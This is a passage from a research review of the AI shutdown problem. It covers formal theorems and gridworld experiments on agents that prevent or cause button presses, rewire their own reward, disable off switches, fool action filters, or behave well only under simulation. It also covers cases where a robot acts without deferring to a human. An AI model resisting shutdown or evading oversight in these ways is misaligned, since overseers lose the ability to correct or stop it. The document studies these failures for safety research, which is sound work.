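The 2015 results might hold only for agents that maximize expected utility, in which case designers could avoid the problem by building another kind of agent. Thornley therefore replaces the utility function with weaker conditions on an agent's preferences and proves three theorems about agents that satisfy them.

His first theorem concerns what he calls a shutdown-influencing state. If the agent leaves the shutdown button alone, it believes the button will be pressed with probability *g*. It can instead try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause one, which raises it to *h*. A press shuts the agent down immediately. The agent's choice changes only these probabilities, and no option requires it to give anything up.

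The agent compares lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible futures with the agent's own probability for each. Thornley assumes that it never picks an action when it strictly prefers another one, and he adds six conditions:

- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action it could take now, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives.
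- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** if two futures differ only in whether the agent tried to interfere with the button, it is indifferent between them.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** the agent doesn't care if probability moves between two parts of a lottery that it is indifferent between.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
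- **Better Chances:** the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers the future in which the button stays unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers the future in which somebody presses it.

The proof first shows that the agent does not value or disvalue any action in this state for its own sake. Shutdown after an attempt at prevention and shutdown after leaving the button alone differ only in what the agent did to the button, so the two indifference conditions imply that the agent is indifferent between them. The same holds for the futures in which it keeps running. Transitivity then implies that if the agent prefers running to shutdown after one of the three actions, it also does after the other two.

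The three actions are now mixtures of the same two outcomes, running and shutdown, in different proportions. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers running to shutdown prefers the mixture with the highest chance of running. Prevention gives that mixture because *f* is the lowest of the three probabilities of shutdown. Backward Induction links the mixtures to the actions, so the agent chooses prevention. If it prefers shutdown, the same reasoning leads it to cause a press.

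The theorem does not require numerical utilities or a desire to survive. Thorstad leaves most of the conditions unchallenged, but notes that some natural responses involve rejecting Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

Whether the theorem applies to a tabular Q-learner again depends on how the button is represented. A Q-learner doesn't predict its next choice, but Thornley requires only that the agent can be modelled as if it had beliefs and preferences, and a fully trained Q-learner often can be. If a press overrides the agent's action, the Q-learner behaves as if *f*, *g* and *h* were all zero. It is never in a shutdown-influencing state, because in such a state the probability the agent assigns to a press must vary with its action. If a press is a state transition, a fully trained Q-learner satisfies the conditions and behaves as the theorem predicts.

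### Why useful agents have a preference about the button

The first theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between running and shutdown. Thornley's second theorem is about how often a useful agent could lack such a preference. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and a further condition, Completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them.

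If an agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. An agent that violates Completeness has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference that can persist when one option is slightly improved. Someone who can't choose between becoming a nurse and becoming a carpenter will probably still be undecided if the carpenter's pay goes up by a pound a week. Completeness rules out such gaps, so if an agent that satisfies it lacks a preference between X and Y, anything the agent prefers to X it also prefers to Y.

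Thornley applies this to an agent that discovers facts. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer, both in short runs that end in an early shutdown and in long runs. If each run can yield zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Each short run can match only one long run, so the agent can be indifferent about at most 6 of these pairs. In each of the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to influence when it shuts down. A real agent's preferences would be less tidy, but the more finely it distinguishes between good and bad results, the smaller the share of pairs it can be indifferent about.

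*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, reaches the same conclusion from the behavior people want. They want a robot that tries to fetch five boxes instead of four while it is running, but doesn't try to swap either outcome for shutdown, or shutdown for either outcome. If it didn't try because it was indifferent between shutdown and each outcome, it would also have to be indifferent between four boxes and five, so no agent with complete and transitive preferences behaves as people want. Thornley agreed in a comment and wrote that his second theorem was meant to make a similar point. The post adds that a one-dimensional reward signal presumably can't train an agent to have incomplete preferences.

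A tabular Q-learner easily meets these conditions because its table holds ordinary numbers, and any two numbers can be compared. It avoids the practical consequence only when its designers keep the shutdown button out of the environment it learns about, so that it never has to choose between running and shutting down.

### What patience does to the price

The first theorem assumes that an agent gives up nothing by interfering with the button. In practice, interfering takes time and energy that a robot could otherwise use to fetch boxes. Thornley's third theorem addresses the hope that this loss will keep agents from interfering.

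The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity, and that a number can represent how far the agent achieves its goal at each step. It also assumes Pareto Indifference, which means that the agent is indifferent between two futures if they have the same numbers at every step and the same moment of shutdown. A patient agent is willing to accept less now in exchange for more later. For every such trade the agent would accept, the theorem gives a case in which it would sacrifice some of its goal now to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button later.

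The fact-finding agent can either find 50 facts at step 1 and be shut down by the overseer at step 2, or spend step 1 preventing the shutdown and then find 101 facts at step 2. If it will run for both steps anyway, even a moderately patient agent should prefer finding 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1. Thornley also supposes that the agent is indifferent between being shut down after step 1 and running for another step without finding any facts. By Transitivity, the agent then prefers to give up the 50 facts, prevent the shutdown and find 101 facts at step 2.

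The less an agent discounts the future, the more it will give up to avoid shutdown. If it adds up facts with a discount factor of γ, it will give up as many as 101 × γ facts at step 1, which is about 50 at γ = 0.5 and 91 at γ = 0.9. This amount grows much faster with γ for an agent with a long future. A robot that would otherwise fetch one box per step forever would lose γ/(1 − γ) boxes, in discounted terms, by shutting down at the next step. To prevent this, it would sacrifice up to 9 boxes now at γ = 0.9 and up to 99 at γ = 0.99.

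An agent that happens to be indifferent between shutdown and its expected future still has an incentive to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. Because it is patient, it can give up a little now to improve that future slightly, and it prefers the improved future to shutdown. It also prefers shutdown to a slightly worse future. So it will accept a small loss to prevent a press in the first case and to cause one in the second.

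Designers could make agents less patient, but an agent that ignores everything beyond the next step isn't much use. Thornley still considers impatience a promising approach. It would work if people could ensure that interfering with the shutdown button always required the agent to give up more than it was willing to.

Thornley is more doubtful about training an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Engineers could lower its reward whenever it blocks someone's way to the button, and it would eventually stop. But there are many other ways to prevent a press, such as misleading arguments, threats, a decoy button, or copies of the agent that don't respond to the button. The agent may have learned to dislike only the methods it was trained on. Its dislike may also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large opportunity it meets after training. He thinks nobody understands current AI systems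 well enough to rule out either possibility. His third theorem makes both more worrying, because a patient agent will sacrifice a lot to find a method that nobody trained it to avoid.

Designers can make a Q-learner as patient as they like by setting γ in its update rule. With γ at 0.99 and the button represented as a state transition, it would learn to give up the large amount of reward in the example to avoid shutdown. If the button instead overrode its actions, it would give up no reward, because its learned values would show no gain from doing so.

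### One reward stream for everything

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, asks whether a single reward could meet all five of the 2015 conditions if the designers chose it well. He proves that it can't, for agents that maximize the discounted sum of one reward across a particular class of problems. These are finite partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent may not see which state it is in and has to act on its beliefs about it. The discount factor lies strictly between 0 and 1, and every problem in the class contains three special elements:

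- **OFF** is an action that moves the agent into an empty state, where it gets a reward of 0 forever.
- **REWIRE** is an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
- **C** is a set of states that people regard as catastrophic, although the agent's reward in them is positive.

In the proof, OFF is worth 0, so an optimal agent doesn't choose it if continuing is worth more. REWIRE is worth more than any honest course of action. If the best genuine reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, honest work yields at most 10, while a constant reward of 2.1 from REWIRE yields 21. Nayebi also constructs a problem in which the agent can reach a very valuable resource only by passing through the catastrophic states C, so the optimal policy does so. He concludes that such agents violate the second condition, which forbids preventing shutdown, and the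 fifth, which requires pursuing the intended goal.

The part about shutdown proves less than the calculation at the start of this section. OFF is the agent's own action, so the proof shows that the agent won't switch itself off, but it doesn't model a person at a button whom the agent could obstruct. The definition of C also excludes an obvious improvement the designers could make, which is a reward that is negative in catastrophic states. The proposition therefore covers rewards that are already wrong in a particular way, for agents with the opportunity to exploit them.

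REWIRE also requires an agent that values the reward signal itself. The agent in the 2015 model scores futures by its current goal, so it would see no benefit in a change that made every outcome score the same. It would protect its goal from the programmers, while Nayebi's agent would overwrite its own reward. Both would be hard to correct, but a fix for one may not work for the other. Nayebi's remedy is to split the reward into five ranked parts, with obedience above usefulness.

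A tabular Q-learner can meet the assumption here, even with action overrides. It maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, and fully observable problems are a special case of Nayebi's class. If it tries REWIRE, it records a very high reward and learns to choose REWIRE again. OFF and REWIRE are irreversible, so the engineers would have to reset the environment many times for the learner to try everything often enough. With such resets, Q-learning provably converges to the policy that Nayebi warns about. The proofs of safe interruptibility show that a learner reaches the optimal policy despite interruptions, and his proposition describes what that policy does when the reward is wrong and the agent can tamper with it. He adds that his argument also holds in the history-dependent environments in Orseau and Armstrong's paper, because it depends only on the rewards that follow OFF or REWIRE.

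### Goals that fit the training data

All of these results take the agent's goal as given. A critic could reply that engineers don't pick goals at random, and that training should favor agents that accept shutdown. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines how much we can expect training to help in situations unlike any the agent has seen.

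*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies decision-making procedures that are retargetable, meaning roughly that a change of goal can easily redirect them from one set of outcomes to another. Staying on leaves more outcomes open than shutting down, so more goals favor staying on.

Krakovna and Kramar apply this to the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training data equally well. When testers move the coin, an agent that has learned the second goal ignores it and runs to the end.

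In this scenario, a trained agent enters a state where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. During training, the agent never visited this state, the shutdown state, or any other state it can reach from here. Some of the reachable states are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. All rewards are zero or positive.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent could stay forever in any of three places. Suppose also that its goal gives a one-time reward of 20 for being in the shutdown state and a reward of 1 per step in each of the three places. Staying in one of those places is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is less than 20, so under this goal the agent shuts down.

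Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the first place produces a new goal. The first place now gives 20 per step, which makes it worth 200, and shutdown gives 1, so the agent stays on. The new goal fits the training data exactly as well as the old one, because the swap changes only states that training never visited. The same swap works for the second and third places, so for every goal that favors shutdown, at least three others favor staying on.

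With *n* such places, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals in this comparison favor avoiding shutdown, which is at least 75% for three places and 99% for ninety-nine. The discount factor has to be high enough for repeat visits to count, and more of the recurrent states qualify as it rises towards 1. The problem is therefore worse for more patient agents, as in Thornley's third theorem.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and call for work that relaxes them. They assume that the agent learns a goal and that training selects this goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. The result probably depends most on the second assumption. A proportion of goals is a probability only if training has no tendency towards some kinds of goal over others, and nothing in the proof supports that. The result also does not cover an agent that has practised shutting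 down, if the practice included the same shutdown state, because that state's reward would then affect the training data and could no longer be swapped freely.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) includes this theorem among several about power-seeking. It argues that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the general claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. It also says results of this general kind are likely to predict behavior better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which a warehouse robot doesn't have.

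A tabular Q-learner doesn't satisfy the assumption that the agent learns a goal it can carry into new situations. It stores a separate row of values for each state. If the robot has never reached a state, and that state doesn't lead back to anything it knows, then nothing it learns elsewhere in the warehouse changes that state's row, and every entry keeps its starting value. If those values are all zero, the robot chooses at random among its actions, including shutting down.

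## The view that the learning objective decides

A tabular Q-learner leaves the button alone if its designers represent a press as an action override, but disables it if they represent a press as a state transition. In both cases the agent learns off-policy and does not plan ahead, so neither fact predicts whether it will disable the button.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) argue that an agent's response to interruption depends on its learning objective, meaning the equation that its policy satisfies once training has converged. Only some objectives give an agent credit for escaping interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to off-policy and on-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt show that this explanation fails for some algorithms. They don't treat planners as a separate class,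 but their account covers them too, because a planner can use the same equation to compute a policy that a learner would approach by trial and error.

### When the executed action is not the chosen one

An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the action the policy picks is the action that happens. Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor, plus one new item:

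P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent executes action *a* in state *s*, given that its policy is π

If nobody interferes, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s). If the overseer freezes the warehouse robot on 90% of its outdoor steps, the probability of standing still outdoors under P_A is at least 0.9, whatever π recommends. Rewards and next states depend on the executed action.

Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme, with θ held fixed, is one choice of P_A. P_A can also describe things other than overseers, such as a worn motor that sometimes slips, random exploration, or the errors caused by compressing a policy to fit on a small chip. It can depend on the whole policy, not only on what the policy recommends in the current state. For example, an overseer might examine the inside of the robot's neural network and let the robot move only if the network looks safe.

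### Two ways to work against an override

An agent can steer towards states where the override is weaker, by jamming the button or by staying out of the overseer's sight. Langlois and Everitt say a learning algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favors policies that do this.

The agent can also leave the world as it is and shape its policy so that the override doesn't trigger, or does less harm when it does. They call this an adversarial policy incentive. If a safety rule stops the robot whenever it drives towards a person at more than walking pace, for example, the robot might learn to drive towards people at exactly walking pace. They mention a similar result from an earlier experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter on its actions.

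The exact definitions use influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show what affects what. P_A affects the reward directly, because it determines which action happens. It may also affect the reward through the policy, if the learning algorithm produces different policies under different overrides. An agent can have an incentive to work against the override only if both routes exist, so it has none if the final policy doesn't depend on P_A. If the routes meet before the one through the policy has passed through any state, the agent can gain by shaping its policy. If they meet at a state or later, it can gain by influencing the state of the world.

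### Four objectives

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the following objectives all lead to an optimal policy, so an algorithm can use any of them, but they lead to different policies once P_A changes what the agent does.

The most direct objective is total reward:

choose π to maximize E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E stands for the expected value when the agent runs with policy π, overrides included. Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms optimize this objective. They try many policies, measure the reward each one collects, and generate new policies close to the best ones. They don't need a record of which states the agent visited or which actions it took. Since the measured reward already includes the effect of every override, the policy with the highest expected reward is the best one for the world with overrides. This objective therefore allows both incentives. A search may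 not find that policy, though. UH-CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that Langlois and Everitt tested, makes small changes to its current policy and can get stuck on one that is better only than similar policies.

Bellman optimality is the objective behind Q-learning:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

π(s) = the action with the highest Q(s, a)

R(s, a) is the expected reward for executing *a* in *s*. P_A does not appear in these equations, so their solution is the policy that would be best if every chosen action were executed. An agent with this policy has neither incentive. The proof takes two lines, but Langlois and Everitt count the result among their more significant ones because it extends the 2016 result on Q-learning from interruptions to every kind of action modification. Q-learning converges to this solution if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often.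 Random exploration doesn't guarantee this, since the override can replace the random actions too.

The other two objectives come from Sarsa, and they share one equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Both also require the policy to pick the action with the highest entry. In an ordinary Markov decision process, *a′* is the next action. With overrides, *a′* could be either the action the agent chooses or the action it executes.

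If *a′* comes from the agent's own policy, P_A again drops out, and the agent has neither incentive. Safe Sarsa converges to this objective if the agent explores enough and its exploration eventually fades. Langlois and Everitt call the algorithm Virtual Sarsa because the agent may never take the next action used in the update.

If *a′* is the executed action, the objective is that of standard Sarsa, and the entries are the true returns of the agent's actual behavior. A state in which the overseer often steps in gets a low value, so the agent avoids it. But when the agent picks its current action, it takes the highest entry in the row as though that action were certain to be executed, so it accounts for overrides at every step except the current one. It therefore has the state incentive without the policy incentive.

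This mismatch means that the objective sometimes has no solution. Suppose an agent has three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2, whatever the agent does later. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. The override applies only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty, and it then forces action 2. If the agent always picks action 1, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should switch to it. But if the agent always picks action 3, the override forces action 2 on the next step, so action 3 is worth only 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8 and the agent should switch back. If the agent mixes the two actions, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should pick it every time. Standard Sarsa therefore has no solution to converge to here, and the convergence proof covers it only where a solution exists.

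A one-step experiment isolates the policy incentive. The agent has three actions, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the override reverses the policy's preferences, so the more probability the policy gives an action, the less often the agent executes it. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action, but because of the override they executed it only about 2% of the time, and their average reward was −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst action 65% of the time and the best one 2% of the time. With that policy, the agent executes the best action about 65% of the time, and its average reward was 0.55.

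Unlike the other algorithms, REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, split its choices almost evenly between the best action and the middle one. It averaged −0.54, the lowest result. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behavior to future work. This is a large gap in the view, because policy-gradient methods are a major family of learning algorithms and none of the four objectives describes them.

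### Why Safe Sarsa ends where Q-learning does

Langlois and Everitt cover all three table-based algorithms with a single theorem. It applies to any learner that updates its table as Sarsa does, except that the next action *a′* can come from any rule, which may change during training as long as it converges. Given suitable learning rates and enough visits to every entry, the table converges to the values that the final rule implies, if such values exist. This holds regardless of how the agent came to visit those entries.

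Q-learning uses the highest entry for *s′*, while Safe Sarsa uses the entry for an action drawn from the agent's own policy. As random exploration fades, that policy comes to pick the action with the highest entry every time, so both algorithms end up with the same rule and table.

The robot outside the door has its entries held at 6 for carrying a box and 2 for standing still. Safe Sarsa's average value rises from 5.8 to 5.98 when the robot picks at random only 1% of the time, and it approaches Q-learning's 6 as the share of random choices approaches zero. If the overseer freezes the robot there on 90% of its steps, standard Sarsa ends up at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4, and exploring less will not bring it closer to 6.

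A defender of the older explanation could reply that Safe Sarsa isn't really on-policy, since during an interruption the agent doesn't follow the policy whose value it estimates. That seems fair, and it makes the disagreement partly about terminology. But standard Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy by any definition, and only the evolution strategy shaped its policy against the override in the three-action experiment.

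### The Off-Switch grid, worked both ways

*AI Safety Gridworlds* contains an environment called Off-Switch, in which a robot has to cross a small grid. The robot loses 1 point per step and gains 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. Episodes last at most 100 steps. The direct path goes through a corridor with an interruption cell, where half the time an overseer stops the robot and keeps it there until the episode ends. The robot can also take a longer path over a button that disables the interruption.

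In the recorded runs included with the *AI Safety Gridworlds* code, the direct path takes 8 steps and earns 50 − 8 = 42, while the path over the button takes 12 steps and earns 50 − 12 = 38. A robot that the overseer stops in the corridor never reaches the goal and loses a point on each of its 100 steps, for a return of −100.

Suppose the interruption is a state transition. The robot tries to go left in the corridor, it gets stuck, and the learner records that going left from this cell leads to getting stuck half the time. The direct path is then worth

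0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

This is far less than 38, so the learner disables the interruption. It would do the same if the overseer interrupted much less often. By the rule p × (V − S) > c, the learner gains by disabling the interruption whenever p × (42 − (−100)) is more than the 4 points it loses on the detour. This is true if the overseer would stop it in more than 4/142, or about 3%, of episodes.

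Now suppose the interruption is an action override. The robot chooses to go left, but the override makes it move up into the wall, and the learner records the action as going up. This lowers the entry for going up, which is correct, because walking into a wall wastes time. The entry for going left changes only when the robot actually goes left, and in those episodes it reaches the goal. The learner therefore compares 42 with 38 and takes the direct path. It will keep taking that path even though it earns −29 per episode on average.

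The two calculations have the same robot, corridor and overseer, and differ only in the action the learner records. *AI Safety Gridworlds* therefore had to change its code so that Rainbow, a deep-learning relative of Q-learning, recorded the step up instead of the intended step left. With that change, Rainbow ignored the interruptions, while A2C, an on-policy agent, learned to press the button.

The agents in both papers discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, although the environment has no discounting. Discounting shrinks the paths' values without changing their ranking. The direct path is worth about 39 without interruptions and about −12 with them, and the path over the button is worth about 33.

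### What the four algorithms learned

Langlois and Everitt trained Q-learning, Safe Sarsa, standard Sarsa and UH-CMA-ES on a slightly altered Off-Switch grid. In the original, whether the overseer stops the robot at a given step depends on whether the overseer stopped it earlier in the episode, and an ordinary Markov decision process doesn't allow that dependence on history. So they added a cell below the interruption cell. The first override moves the robot into the new cell, and further overrides keep it there.

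They used the same four algorithms in Whisky-Gold, another environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which tests whether an agent avoids damaging itself. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin, and a flask of whisky worth 5 points stands on the direct path. After drinking the whisky, the agent moves at random most of the time. In the original grid, walking around the flask takes 6 steps and earns 50 − 6 = 44 points. The path through the flask takes 4 steps, so it would earn 50 + 5 − 4 = 51 if the agent could still walk straight.

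Langlois and Everitt made this grid smaller so that the agents could learn faster. Since random steps do less harm on a small grid, they also biased those steps away from the goal. In their version, a drunk agent that chooses to go right does so only 19% of the time and goes left 36% of the time.

They judged each trained policy by its first real decision, which was whether to head for the button or the flask, or away from it:

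| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | highest entry | No | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa | drawn from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Standard Sarsa | executed action | Yes | No |
| UH-CMA-ES | none; it scores whole policies | Yes | No |

The paper's main text gives 15 runs per algorithm and 100 million steps, but the appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million steps and adds that every run of an algorithm ended in the same behavior. The least secure result is for Safe Sarsa in Off-Switch, where the average probability of disabling the switch rose near the end of training and individual runs went back and forth between the two paths. Langlois and Everitt think this probably comes from the learning rate, which they fixed at 0.1 in this environment because the usual declining rate was extremely slow. A fixed rate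 doesn't meet the conditions of their theorem, so these runs aren't evidence against the theorem, but they don't cleanly confirm it either.

In another environment, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy before letting it act for real. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit a flawed reward outside it.

### Ignoring the button means ignoring the whisky

No algorithm behaved well in both environments. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while standard Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. This happened because drunkenness in these experiments also overrides the agent's actions. When a drunk Q-learner tries to go right and stumbles left, it records a step left, so its value estimate for going right stays as high as if it were sober. In the original grid, it would therefore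 value drinking at 51 and avoiding the whisky at 44, and would drink.

A warehouse robot trained in this way would have the same defect. Suppose driving over a rough patch of floor damages its steering, so that it often turns left when it selects a right turn. The robot will keep taking the shortcut over the rough patch, because its table holds the value of each turn it actually makes and does not reflect that it can no longer reliably make the turns it selects.

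Small changes to the update can remove this indifference. Rainbow can update on the reward from a single step or from several consecutive steps. *AI Safety Gridworlds* used a single step, because Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when it used three. Three-step updates include the stumbles in the estimate. They would probably also make Rainbow more sensitive to interruptions, which is a reason to be careful with the claim that any algorithm descended from Q-learning ignores them.

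Langlois and Everitt propose representing the two events differently to get both environments right. If the learner records the action it intended after drinking, the stumbling counts as part of the environment's response, and Q-learning avoids the flask. If it records the executed action in the corridor, it still ignores the off switch. But this works only if the effect of drinking depends only on what the policy would do in the current state. An override that depends on the rest of the policy, such as one that follows an inspection of the agent's network, can't be represented as a state transition this way.

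It also requires designers to sort events into overrides and transitions before training starts. They can do this for a flask and a switch on a small grid, but it is harder in a real warehouse, where an overseer who carries the robot indoors changes the world as well as the robot's action. If the designers overlook some kind of damage and leave it classed as an override, the robot will never learn to avoid it.

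Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, found a similar trade-off in language models. The models planned routes through both environments and, after every three attempts, rewrote their instructions for the next three. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reflect only on its reward, it learned to walk around the whisky but kept taking the 12-step path over the button. Gallego then added a bare warning for each dangerous action, and the model took the direct path and still avoided the whisky. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a median return of only 13 or 14 in Off-Switch with every method, so its results there don't distinguish between the methods.

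So a second signal can do what a single reward did not. In Off-Switch, however, the warning went off when the agent stepped on the button, so somebody had already identified the button as the thing to protect. Gallego argues that it is easier to flag a dangerous action than to write a rule against it. This is plausible for a button on a grid, but less so for Thornley's concern, the many indirect ways an agent could prevent a press.

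### Where the view leaves planners

Planning is neither necessary nor sufficient for resistance. The evolution strategy has no model of the world, yet it learned to disable the off switch. Value iteration is a planning method that computes a policy from a complete model of how the world responds to actions. It solves the same Bellman optimality equations as Q-learning, so its policy will take the direct path through the corridor if the model leaves out the overrides. The second warehouse robot jammed its button because its model included the press as an event in the world.

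Langlois and Everitt conclude that designers can "intentionally blind agents from certain properties of their environment" to make them easier to control. Arbital used almost the same word to criticize Q-learning's indifference to interruptions. The two positions are compatible. An agent could know that the overseer will stop it in the corridor and still choose its path using an equation that ignores that knowledge. The Arbital entry expresses doubt that anyone would end up with a highly capable agent of this kind.

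Ordinary engineering gives some support to that doubt. In the Off-Switch grid, an agent that ignores interruptions averages −29 and one that disables the switch gets 38. A developer who trains many agents and keeps whichever performs best in practice is running a crude evolution strategy that optimizes total reward, whatever equation each agent was trained with. To avoid this, the developer would have to count only the episodes without interruptions, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* does, even when the agents' real results look bad.

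The framework also leaves out most of what Soares and colleagues wanted. A forum post summarizing the paper, also titled *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, calls agents that ignore overrides corrigible, but notes that an override changes particular actions and never the policy itself. The framework therefore doesn't address how a robot would respond to programmers who want to replace its goal.

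## The view that the difficulty is overstated

The second warehouse robot treats the person at the button much like the rain, as something that may stop it fetching boxes. But people usually have a reason for pressing a stop button, and a robot that takes that reason into account may achieve its own goal better if it does not interfere with the button.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell make this case in *The Off-Switch Game*. They change the robot's goal to producing value for the human, and they make the robot unsure what the human values.

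### The off-switch game

Suppose the robot is considering a plan to clear an aisle by stacking boxes against the back door. The plan is worth U to the human, who knows the value of U, while the robot doesn't. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, disabling the off switch if necessary. The result is worth U.
- It can announce the plan and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
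- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Let U, the value of the robot's plan, be +10 or −10 with equal probability. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, and switching itself off is also worth 0. If the robot waits, the human approves the plan when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −10, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot leaves the switch alone because waiting has the highest expected value, and nobody has to add a rule or a reward for shutting down.

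Waiting has an advantage only because the human's choice depends on the value of the plan. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of the plan's value, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 0 = 0, no better than acting. For any fixed chance of a press that is independent of U, waiting never beats the better of the other two options. This was true for the second warehouse robot, because its model included a probability that the overseer would press the button but no reason for pressing it.

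Uncertainty about the goal doesn't usually change an agent's behavior. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent that is unsure of its reward can act exactly as if its reward were the average of the possible rewards, as long as it can't learn more about the reward. Here the robot can learn more, because the human's decision is evidence about U. If it averaged first, it would score the plan at 0 and see no benefit in waiting for that decision.

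*The Off-Switch Game* proves in general that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

### Human error and the robot's confidence

Let *q* be the robot's probability that the plan is worth +10, and let *e* be the probability that the human makes the wrong choice, in either direction. Acting at once is then worth 20*q* − 10, and waiting is worth 10 × (*q* − *e*):

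| Robot's confidence in the plan | Acting at once | Waiting, human never errs | Waiting, human errs 10% of the time | Waiting, human errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 6.9 |

If the human never makes mistakes, the advantage of waiting falls from 5 to 0.1 as the robot's confidence rises from 50% to 99%, and reaches zero when the robot is certain. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the advantage can be negative. In this example, the robot waits only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong about the plan.

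People often wouldn't want an agent to let someone switch it off when that person understands its task less well than it does. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

Their own model of error is a little more realistic, because the human in it errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

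Δ = σ² × (how steeply approval rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

A correction is a human decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections don't come at random, and the second is what it would lose if they did. So the robot waits when it is unsure and the human responds to the plan's value, and acts alone when it is confident and the human is erratic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

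Designers can't secure deference by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick a plan worth proposing. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more plans to choose from.

### Why there is no general guarantee

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the human is perfect. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows this with an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking's value to its user, Alice, could be anything from −10 to 90, all equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, since she approves 90% of the time and a hotel she likes is worth 45 on average.

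Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability *e*, perhaps because the line is bad or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking and obeying is then worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so booking without asking is better once *e* passes about 1.2%. In the aisle example, a 90% confident robot tolerated an error rate of up to 10%. The assistant tolerates much less because booking a bad hotel loses only 5 on average, while wrongly turning down a good one loses 45.

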